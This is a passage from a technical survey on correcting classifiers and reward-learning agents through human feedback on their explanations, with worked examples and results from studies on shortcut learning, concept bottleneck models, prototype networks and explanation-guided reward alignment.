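Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks, using shortcuts they had mostly planted themselves. One test used the grids of coloured pixels in which a rule about the corners and a rule about the top row always give the same label. Networks trained on labels alone learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the networks switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 marked grids, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every small training batch included some of them. With intermediate amounts of feedback, the networks used a mixture of the two rules.

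Their test with handwritten digits is closer to the ruler problem. They put a small grey patch in a random corner of each image. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on labels alone got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised accuracy on the test images to about 96%, the same as the network achieves on ordinary digits.

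The amount of information in a mask also matters. On the coloured grids, networks needed almost 10,000 labelled examples to reach 95% accuracy without a mask, but fewer than 100 when the mask covered everything except the corners. Such a mask rules out every other explanation, so it effectively reveals where the answer is. When the mask covered only the corners, the networks did worse than with no mask until they had enough examples. Ross and colleagues suggest that the remaining rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can differ in colour in 24 ways and four corners can match in only four.

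λ1 is hard to choose by the usual method, which is to try several values and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. If the held-out photographs contain the same rulers as the training photographs, this method favors values that let the network rely on the rulers. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the penalty on reasons is about as large as the cross-entropy. In their tests, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but with a much larger one the penalty outweighed the labels and the network guessed at random.

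They also tried a method that needs no marks. After training one network, they masked the features it was most sensitive to, trained another network with a penalty on those features, and repeated the process. This produced networks that reach similar accuracy for different reasons, and an expert could inspect them and choose one. On the digits with patches, the second network already recovered normal accuracy, but some later ones used the patches again.

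### CAIPI and altered copies

The penalty requires a model with gradients. CAIPI, by Teso and Kersting, does not, because it delivers the correction as ordinary training data. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on a small set of labelled cases.
2. Select an unlabelled case.
3. Predict its label.
4. Explain the prediction with LIME.
5. Show the case, the prediction and the explanation to a person. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have counted.
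6. Make several copies of the case with the marked parts altered and the label unchanged.
7. Add the case and its copies to the training set, retrain, and start again from step 2 until the classifier is good enough or the budget runs out.

In the two-feature example, the dermatologist marks the ruler in a melanoma photograph (1, 1), and CAIPI adds a copy (1, −1) that is still labelled "melanoma". The clinic's own photographs included no such example. The model with weights 3 and 3 gives this copy a melanoma probability of 0.5, for a cross-entropy of 0.69. The model with weights 6 and 0 gives it 0.998, for a cross-entropy of 0.002. The two models no longer fit the training data equally well, so training on labels can now favour the second.

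The effect of a correction depends largely on how the program alters the marked part. Teso and Kersting list three options: random values, a chosen alternative value, or the value from another training example with the same label. The last would be useless here, because every other melanoma in the training set has a ruler too. Ross and colleagues object more generally that someone has to design suitable alterations for each kind of data. For a photograph, that means deciding what should fill the space where the ruler was.

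Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading patch that Ross and colleagues had put on digits. A network trained without corrections got 48% of the test images right. With one copy of each training image, it got 82%, and with three or five copies it got 85%, about the same as a network trained with the gradient penalty. The experiment did not test the whole cycle, because simulated corrections covered every training image and no one selected cases or looked at explanations.

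Teso and Kersting tested the cycle itself on the coloured grids, again with simulated corrections. They used two linear classifiers that differed in their regularization. One penalized the squares of its weights, which encourages a classifier to spread weight across features that occur together, like the lesion and the ruler. The corrections had little effect on this classifier, which kept using both rules. The other penalized the absolute sizes of its weights, which favours using few features. It moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections supported that rule, and it learned the top-row rule faster when they supported that one. Whether the same feedback works can therefore depend on the model being trained.

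Text is a harder case because it is often unclear which words are irrelevant. Ross and colleagues trained a network to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one. The network associated "church" with Christianity, which makes sense, but it also associated "13" with Christianity and "edu" with atheism, which does not. People could reasonably disagree about whether to correct its associations of "freedom" with atheism and "friends" with Christianity. Teso and Kersting ran CAIPI on posts from the same two newsgroups. Instead of asking people which words were relevant, they used a statistical procedure to choose about a fifth of them. The corrections steadily brought the classifier's explanations closer to this list, on both the posts CAIPI selected for feedback and the test posts. This shows little about whether a person would accept the explanations.

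Adding altered copies to the training data takes up storage and slows training, while penalizing attributions adds no data. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that training on altered images raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points once a shortcut stopped working. Constraining attributions raised it by at most 1.6 points and mainly made the explanations look better.

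### Sugar-beet leaves on agar

The early experiments used shortcuts that the researchers had planted. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) dealt with one that had arisen by accident in a laboratory. The researchers wanted to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. Their biologists sprayed plants with spores, cut small discs from the leaves and laid the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed the discs on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which recorded many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. The data contained 504 images of healthy tissue and 1,906 of tissue from sprayed plants, about half of which showed visible spots. The researchers also extracted ordinary colour images from the hyperspectral ones.

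A network that used the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on infected leaves), which was suspiciously high for a difficult task. The researchers checked the network with Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map from the last network layer that still preserves positions in the image. The maps covered the tissue of healthy leaves, but for infected leaves they covered the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones, a difference that would be of no use for classifying plants in a field.

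A plant physiologist examined the predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this decision into a mask for each image that marked everything except the leaf as irrelevant. They then retrained the network from its original starting point with Ross and colleagues' penalty, applying it to the layer that Grad-CAM uses rather than to the pixels. The expert gave one general judgement that covered all 2,410 images, and the loop ran only once.

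| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

After the correction, the hyperspectral network's heat maps highlighted only the leaves. On infected leaves, they often highlighted individual disease spots, which the original network had mostly ignored. But Schramowski and colleagues trained the network to produce such maps and chose λ1 by inspecting them, so the maps are weak evidence that the network had stopped using the agar.

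Replacing the backgrounds is a better test because it changes the input and not the explanation. Without the original agar, the uncorrected network did much worse, and with one of the two replacements it did no better than chance. The corrected network did better with both, but its accuracy still fell from 95% to 87% and 82%. It may still have used the agar a little, or the artificial backgrounds may have disrupted it because its training data included none. Schramowski and colleagues warn that unfamiliar test data can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to a model's faults. Still, the experiment gives fairly good evidence that the correction changed what the network used, though it lowered accuracy by four percentage points on images where the shortcut worked.

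The correction was less successful with ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ1 from 0.1 to 1,000, and none gave acceptable heat maps in all five training runs. The networks with the 87% accuracy shown in the table still relied partly on the background. This is probably because the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images lack, so networks penalised for using the agar had less other evidence to use instead.

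Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that recognized horses partly by a text tag in the corner of the horse photographs. The heat maps moved off the tag, and overall accuracy across the five kinds of animal and vehicle in the test fell from 78% to 73%. The test images still had the tag, so some loss was to be expected. The result does not show whether the network became better at recognizing horses without the tag.

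### Penalizing wrong reasons or rewarding right ones

A dermatologist could also mark the lesion as relevant. Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which Teso and colleagues include in their overview, uses such marks to reward a network for responding to the regions that people consider important.

Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant features because a network that is rightly confident often has small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Schramowski and colleagues had a different reason. Even experts may not know which features are relevant. In early leaf spot, an infected leaf can look healthy, so a biologist could not mark the part that shows the disease but could still say that the evidence was not in the agar.

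In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue for showing a model the right reason for a decision rather than the wrong ones. They think this is much easier than listing every mistake a model might make, and that a network which avoids the listed mistakes may still not learn the right reason. If people do know about a shortcut, Tao and Shokri would remove it from the images and train on the clean data.

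That advice would have been practical for the leaves, since the researchers already had a mask for every image and could have blacked out the agar. But the network would then have trained only on leaves without a background, so someone would also have to black out the background of each new image. A network trained with the penalty can take the original images and needs masks only during training.

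The two-feature example shows a weakness of each approach. A reward might raise the lesion's weight from 3 to 6 and leave the ruler's at 3. The probability for a melanoma without a ruler would then rise from 0.5 to 0.95, but the model would still use the ruler. A penalty on the ruler would remove that dependence, but if the photographs also contained coloured patches, the weight could move to the patches instead of the lesion. The two approaches differ less when people mark everything outside the relevant region as irrelevant, as in the leaf study.

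Tao and Shokri also object that the cross-entropy and the penalty can push a network's parameters in opposite directions, so that the two partly cancel and training stalls. Their method therefore alternates between two stages. In one, the whole network trains on labels in the usual way. In the other, the network processes a version of the image showing only the region a person marked, such as a bird's beak. A small added layer then trains to make the internal features of the full image resemble those of the marked region, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

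They compared this method with training on labels alone and with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. One task used simple drawings of triangles pointing up or down, and another used simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. The third used photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, which look almost the same except for the size of their beaks. In some experiments, they added small squares that revealed the answer to the training images but not to the test images.

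| Task and number of training images | Labels only | Penalty on wrong reasons | Reward for right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and cats, 50 | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| Foxes and cats, 1,000 | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Triangles, 100 | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| Birds, 60 | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| Foxes and cats with misleading squares, 1,000 | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| Birds with misleading squares, 60 | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

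The reward did best in all of these tests, and the penalty often did no better than labels alone. Networks trained with the marked regions also agreed with one another more often. With 50 drawings of foxes and cats, pairs of networks trained on the same labels alone gave the same answer for 56% of the test images, barely above chance. Adding the marked regions raised this to 92.7%. One would expect this if many rules fit a few labels and the marks rule out most of those rules.

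The results for misleading squares are only weak evidence that the method prevents reliance on shortcuts. With 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats, the squares reduced the rewarded networks' accuracy from 90.3% to 72.8%, so these networks evidently still used the shortcut. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot make a model use only the right reasons. In the bird photographs, the squares did not reduce accuracy even for networks trained on labels alone, so that test provides little evidence about resistance to shortcuts.

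The comparison may also somewhat favour the new method. For the drawings, Tao and Shokri tried nine combinations of learning rates (the size of each training step) for their own method but seem to have used a single rate for the other two. Their datasets were also small, so they mostly tested whether marks can make up for a shortage of examples, whereas the penalty was designed for cases where examples are plentiful but share a known fault.

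In their method, people mark the relevant regions before training begins and never see an explanation from the network. They therefore have no chance to discover a shortcut they had not thought of, as the researchers did when they saw heat maps of the agar.

Tao and Shokri argue that marks are worth their price. They estimate that marks cost 3.6 cents per image on a crowdsourcing service, compared with 1.2 cents for a label. Their figures support this argument only for very small datasets. For the foxes and cats, 50 images with labels and marks would cost $2.40 and give 75.0% accuracy, while 500 images with labels alone would cost $6.00 and give 75.4%. But 500 images with labels and marks would cost $24 and give 87.4%, while 1,500 images with labels alone would cost $18 and give 88.1%.

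## What changes when the decision is computed from the explanation?

A heat map comes from a separate calculation about a classifier, so training can improve the map without improving the classifier as much. Concept bottleneck models instead compute the decision from the explanation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for neural networks. A concept detector first turns the input into a list of scores for concepts that people have named, such as "irregular border". A predictor then computes the decision from those scores alone. The list is called a bottleneck because everything about the input that affects the decision has to pass through it.

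Training requires concept labels as well as the right answers. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use the concept labels. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives the detector's scores only once the model is in use. In sequential training, the detector learns first and the predictor then learns from its scores. In joint training, both stages learn at once, and the loss is the penalty for wrong decisions plus λ times the penalty for wrong concepts. When λ is small, the detector's scores can depart from the concept labels if this improves the decisions.

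### One corrected concept

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skin-lesion classifier has three concepts, each with a score from 0 to 1, and computes

z = 4 × irregular border + 3 × uneven colour + 2 × wide lesion − 3

It converts z into a probability of melanoma with the same logistic formula as the earlier two-feature model. A benign mole lies beside a ruler, and the detector incorrectly identifies the ruler's markings as an irregular border. The dermatologist sees the three scores and sets the first to 0.

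| | Irregular border | Uneven colour | Wide lesion | z | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| After the correction | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.7 | 0.15 |

The diagnosis changes immediately, without any training. Researchers call this kind of correction a test-time intervention. It doesn't change the detector, so the detector will make the same mistake on the next mole beside a ruler.

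Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions by having a program look up the true concept values. One of their tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Accuracy also improved in another task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, but only after the program had corrected several randomly chosen groups of attributes. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a well-informed choice of which concepts to correct could reduce the error more than ten times as much as the existing baseline, for the same number of corrections.

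The explanation can also be text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a text classifier labels an image using only its caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. But a program picked the concept, choosing one typical of the correct class, which partly revealed the answer. A person who did not know the answer would probably help less.

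### Making a correction last

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reuses corrections. When someone corrects the concepts for an image, the system saves the correction with the detector's internal encoding of that image. If a new image's encoding is close enough to a stored one, the system applies the correction saved with the nearest one. The next mole that resembles the one the dermatologist corrected would then get a score of 0 for "irregular border", although the detector itself would still be wrong.

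They tested this on the bird photographs and on the simpler task of deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, where the concept is the digit itself. They also compared the memory with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the examples behind the corrections.

| Test | Accuracy without memory | With memory | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, in photographs altered by blur, noise and so on | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
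| Digits, with very few nines in the training data | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, with misleading colours in the training data | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory helped in every test, but fine-tuning helped more in two of the three. The bird test was also fairly easy for a memory, because the stored corrections came from unaltered versions of the same photographs. Steinmann and colleagues argue that the memory takes fewer resources to update than the network, and that people can inspect it and delete wrong corrections. Until someone deletes a wrong correction, the system repeats it on every similar image. The experiments could not show how often this happens, because their simulated feedback was always right.

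The same memory can flag images that resemble past mistakes for a person to review. On the digits with misleading colours, it ranked a random mistake above a random correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's own confidence. However, the memory had an advantage in this comparison because it was given a few examples without the misleading colours.

A detector can also be right while the predictor relies on the wrong concept. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduces a dataset for this problem called CLEVR-Hans, made of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In one class, every scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. As with the red sports car, a heat map cannot show whether the network responds to the cube's colour.

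Their model first converts the scene into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. A second network classifies the scene from the table, and an attribution method scores how much each entry contributed. Training then penalizes attributions that disagree with the user's feedback, much as in the pixel-based methods, but the user can now object to a specific property such as "grey". With simulated feedback based on the true class rules, accuracy on the test images rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. Correcting the heat maps of an ordinary image classifier raised its accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.8%.

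Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule for all scenes, that the colour grey should never count. This raised accuracy on the class with the grey cubes from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The three classes have equal numbers of test images, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. They mention only the small overall gain. The results varied widely between training runs, but this looks like error shifting, in which a correction removes one error while creating, enlarging or hiding another.

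### Rejecting a prototype

Some classifiers explain their decisions with examples instead of names. A prototype network stores small patches from its training images, called prototypes, compares them with parts of each new image, and adds up the weighted similarities to reach a decision. The explanation shows which parts of the image resemble which prototypes. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a method for correcting these networks. A person looks at each prototype alongside the images that match it best and rejects it if it shows something irrelevant, such as the sea behind a bird. She can also mark good prototypes to keep. Training then continues with two extra loss terms. One penalizes prototypes that resemble a rejected patch, and the other rewards prototypes that stay close to the approved ones.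 The cycle repeats until she has nothing left to reject.

In one test, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to photographs of three bird species. After three corrections, one for each square, the network performed as well as one trained on photographs without squares. A rival method that penalizes activity on irrelevant pixels did worse, even with a mask for every training image.

They also tried the method on five species whose natural backgrounds misled the network. After the user rejected a prototype of tree branches, the network learned to use a chain that appeared with the same species, which the user also had to reject. Two rounds of corrections removed every prototype the user objected to. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, though it fell slightly for one species. In a harder test, detecting Covid in chest X-rays from collections not used in training, the score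 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement that still left the network a poor classifier.

Because ProtoPDebug uses a penalty, a rejected prototype can remain in the network. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) compared ProtoPDebug with Proto-RSet, using a user's feedback on a network that relied on coloured patches. After correction with ProtoPDebug, 21 prototypes (6.3% of the total) still focused mostly on the patches. Proto-RSet left seven, all of which the user had failed to identify. Proto-RSet's developers ran the comparison, and with only one user, but it shows the advantage of treating a rejection as binding.

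### Concept leakage

The main objection to concept bottleneck models is that a concept's score can carry information about things other than the concept, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose the detector gives irregular borders a score of 0.95 if there is a ruler in the picture and 0.85 if there is not. Both scores correctly indicate an irregular border, so the detector looks perfectly accurate. But the predictor can learn to infer from the higher score that a ruler is present, and raise the probability of melanoma. The decision still depends only on the scores, but a dermatologist who sees "irregular border: 0.95" has no reason to suspect that the ruler affected it.

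Joint training seems especially likely to cause leakage, because it rewards the detector for any score that improves the decision. One of Koh and colleagues' joint models of knee X-rays, trained with λ at 0.01, did slightly worse when given the true concept values in place of its own scores. Their bird models may show the same effect. The independent model misclassified 24.0% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network without concepts 17.5%. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the decisions, so some of the joint model's advantage may come from information outside the named concepts.

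*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how much a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a concept's score reveals more about the decision than the concept's true value does. In inter-concept leakage, the score reveals too much about another concept.

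*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated task leakage for several designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers and so have more room for extra information, scored 0.098. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not show that the explanation produced the decision.

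The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to restrict the information that gets through. Rounding would turn both 0.95 and 0.85 into 1. It would not help if the detector gave a high score for an irregular border whenever the image contained a ruler, because the ruler would then determine the rounded score.

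*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a training penalty on how much the concepts reveal about the input, while preserving what they reveal about the answer. The paper reports higher accuracy throughout and much less leakage across six kinds of concept model and three image datasets. It concludes that leakage harms how well a model uses concepts far more than how well it detects them, so a model can recognize concepts almost perfectly and still make poor decisions from them.

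Another approach adds a separate channel for information that the named concepts miss. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal by Sawada and Nakamura to add unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, on the theory that leakage occurs because the list of concepts is too short. This can restore accuracy, but a person cannot correct a concept without knowing what it means. The extra channel can also undermine corrections to the named concepts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) cites earlier findings that, on unfamiliar inputs, models with such a channel could not regain their accuracy even when researchers supplied the true value of every concept.

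### When a true correction makes the decision worse

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be harmless if two conditions hold: the extra channel contains all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack, and the information about each named concept stays in that concept's own score. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that these conditions are not enough. Even if the second holds exactly and the first almost exactly, replacing a wrong concept score with the true value can increase the expected error by any amount.

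This can happen because the predictor learns to compensate for the detector's mistakes. Suppose the skin classifier has an extra channel that responds to rulers, and its detector gives wide lesions a width score of 0.2 instead of 1 whenever a ruler is present. That lowers z by 1.6 in the formula above, so the predictor might learn during training to add 1.6 for a ruler. A wide benign mole beside a ruler, with a border score of 0 and a colour score of 0.1, then gets z = 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.6 − 3 = −0.7, or a 33% probability of melanoma. When the dermatologist corrects the width score to 1, the predictor still adds 1.6. Her accurate correction therefore raises z to 0.9 and the probability to 71%, which changes a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

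Verghese and colleagues tested how often corrections do harm, using bird classifiers with an extra channel. They trained models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Harm was more common when the 50 concepts left more of the answer unexplained. One existing remedy trains the model to do well once every concept is correct. With this remedy, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was still higher at some point than with no corrections. These intermediate points matter because a person would rarely check all 50 concepts. Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty for any single correction that increases the loss, which reduced the share of such orders to 51.4%. Accuracy remained at about 78%.

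These percentages make the problem look larger than it was in this experiment, because they count any increase in average loss, however small. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054 with the existing remedy and 0.0004 with the added penalty. But the average can hide serious harm to individual cases, and real users would not choose concepts at random.

### The costs of a fixed vocabulary

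Someone has to label the concepts before training can begin. This is reasonable where experts already record them, as radiologists do when they grade arthritis. The labels can reduce the number of examples a model needs. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the data as an ordinary network did with all of it.

How a fixed list of concepts affects accuracy depends on how much of the task the list covers. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to determine the grade, and the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. The bird attributes left out more of what the task required, and accuracy fell. Concepts can also protect against shortcuts. When Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own kind of background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing, the ordinary network misclassified 62.7%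 of the birds and the joint bottleneck model misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds and was less closely tied to any one of them. The concept of irregular borders might offer less protection against using rulers as a shortcut for identifying melanoma, because both are more common in photographs of melanomas.

The concept labels can be wrong. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels so noisy that they gave every training photograph of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same species-level labels. A bird photographed from behind can therefore have the label "striped breast". A detector can predict that label only from something other than the breast, so training on it makes leakage more likely. For the knees, most of the "true" values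 that the program supplied as corrections came from a single radiologist.

People may also leave wrong concepts uncorrected. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or birds as one of two sparrow species. Some worked alone, and others saw a model's answer, with or without its six concepts. One group could also change the concepts and see the answer update. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right 80% of the time.

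| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The group as a whole changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts for the sparrows and 22% for the emails, where it was less clear whether a concept such as "time pressure" was present. Those who did change concepts for the sparrows scored 86%, significantly better than people who saw only the answer. They may have been more attentive, although Bogani and colleagues point out that people who changed concepts for the emails showed no such gain.

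## How can feedback on explanations correct what an agent is trying to achieve?

An agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, takes a series of actions to pursue a goal set by its reward function, the rule that scores states or outcomes. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often have the agent infer one from examples of behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But the examples may fit several reward functions, and an agent that learns the wrong one can behave well in familiar situations and pursue the wrong goal in new ones.

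*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) proposes a general framework for catching such mistakes. The agent explains its behaviour, and a critic accepts or rejects the behaviour and the explanation separately. If the critic rejects either, the agent collects more feedback on both and uses it to improve. The explanation can be an attribution or ordinary language. The paper presents this as a departure from AI methods that collect feedback only on behaviour. Teso and Kersting did something similar for classifiers in 2018, but here the feedback is meant to correct the agent's goal.

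### A dog without an owner

Their example is a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. The driver always stops for a pedestrian who is crossing the road with dogs, and the recordings never show a dog crossing alone. At least four reward functions fit this behaviour. If we take each one literally, they reward stopping in different situations:

| Reward function | Pedestrian with dogs | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
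|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: stop for pedestrians | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| R2: stop for pedestrians with dogs | Yes | No | No | No |
| R3: stop for pedestrians or dogs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| R4: stop for any object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The developers want the car to learn R3, but it might learn R2. More recordings from the same streets may not help, and staging the missing situation could be dangerous.

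The critic therefore asks the car to explain its reward in a situation that the recordings do contain, a pedestrian with dogs. A car that has learned R2 might attribute 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the two together and 0.1 to other objects. The low figure for the dogs suggests that the car might not stop for a dog alone. The critic rejects this explanation and prefers the car's next one, which is based on R3, so the car's goal improves even though nobody has recorded a lone dog.

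The critic has to notice that 0.15 is too low, but doesn't have to think of the lone dog beforehand. Mahmud and colleagues consider this kind of assessment simple enough for non-experts, which seems optimistic because most people don't know what the number should be. Comparing two explanations is probably easier.

### How REVEALE works

The framework's main example is an earlier algorithm, REVEALE, which Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, describe in detail. It starts from ranked pairs of trajectories. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states that the agent passes through, and its total reward R(τ) is the sum of the rewards for those states. The algorithm then works as follows:

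1. Calculate how probable each reward function R is, given the rankings.
2. Take the most probable reward function and use it to explain the reward at several test states, which the critic or the program selects from the recorded data.
3. Ask the critic to approve or reject each explanation. After a rejection, the critic either supplies the correct attribution or ranks the rejected explanation against one from another probable reward function.
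4. Eliminate every reward function that conflicts with the feedback, and recalculate the probabilities of the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the critic approves every explanation.

Step 1 uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which also turned people's choices between robot clips into scores. For each pair in which τ1 ranks above τ2, it gives the probability of that ranking, and the algorithm multiplies these probabilities together:

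P(rankings | R) = ∏ e^(βR(τ1)) / (e^(βR(τ1)) + e^(βR(τ2)))

The constant β expresses how reliably the rankings follow the reward. If β is zero, every ranking is a coin toss. If β is very large, a single contrary ranking practically rules out a reward function. Bayes' rule then combines this result with P(R), the probability of the reward function before any evidence:

P(R | rankings) ∝ P(rankings | R) × P(R)

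Step 4 adds a factor for the feedback on explanations:

P(R | rankings, feedback) ∝ P(feedback | R) × P(rankings | R) × P(R)

The likelihood P(feedback | R) is zero if R violates any of the feedback and the same constant for every other R. If the critic has supplied or approved an explanation, the explanation generated from R must match it exactly. If the critic has ranked one explanation above another, the explanation generated from R must be closer to the preferred one.

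Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car receives one reward for stopping when a pedestrian is in the road and another when dogs are. Three candidate reward functions are equally probable at first. Pedestrians and dogs always appear together in the recordings, so the car receives both rewards whenever it stops. The two rewards add up to 4 under every candidate, so the rankings cannot distinguish between the candidates.

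| Weights (pedestrian, dogs) | Probability after ranking behaviour | After the critic ranks (2, 2) above (4, 0) | After the critic also ranks (2, 2) above (0, 4) | Reward for stopping for a lone dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 4 |

The candidate (0, 4) remains after the critic's first ranking because it is closer to (2, 2) than to (4, 0). An agent using it would ignore a pedestrian without dogs, so the critic needs another ranking to remove this candidate.

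*REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), also lets the critic give no answer. It keeps the best reward function found so far, judged by how well it fits the rankings and how closely its explanations match the critic's preferences.

When the reward function is a neural network, calculating these probabilities can take too much computing power. In that case, REVEALE trains the network on a loss that adds a penalty for violating the trajectory rankings to a penalty, weighted by λ, for violating the feedback on explanations. The second penalty resembles the one Ross and colleagues used for classifiers. The feedback is no longer binding, because a network that violates some of it can still have a lower total loss if it fits the rankings better.

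In both versions, the critic's feedback on behaviour comes only from the rankings collected at the start. The loop collects feedback on explanations alone, so it tests only part of the accept-or-reject framework.

### One perfect explanation or seven rankings

Mahmud and colleagues prove that one perfect explanation can be enough. They assume a linear reward function, a weighted sum of a state's features:

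R(s) = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …

The input gradient that Ross and colleagues used as an explanation consists of the weights when the function is linear, so it is the same at every state. A critic who supplies the correct gradient for one state therefore supplies the whole reward function. But someone who can do this could write the reward function down and skip the training. Mahmud and colleagues describe such feedback as the ideal case and consider rankings more realistic.

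The proof also implies that approving one gradient explanation settles the relative weights of every feature, because REVEALE treats an approved explanation as exactly right. In the example above, a critic might approve (4, 0) because pedestrians obviously matter. The algorithm would then eliminate the correct candidate, (2, 2), and the car would never learn to stop for a lone dog.

For rankings, they calculate how much feedback is enough. Each gradient explanation is a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of possible reward functions. Ranking one explanation above another divides this space in two and removes the half closer to the rejected explanation. If the explanations are random, each ranking removes half of what is left on average, so a fraction 1/2^k remains after k rankings. To remove x% of the space, we need

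1/2^k = 1 − x/100, which gives k = log2(1/(1 − x/100)).

Four rankings are enough for a 90% reduction (k = log2(10) ≈ 3.3), and seven are enough for 99% (k = log2(100) ≈ 6.6).

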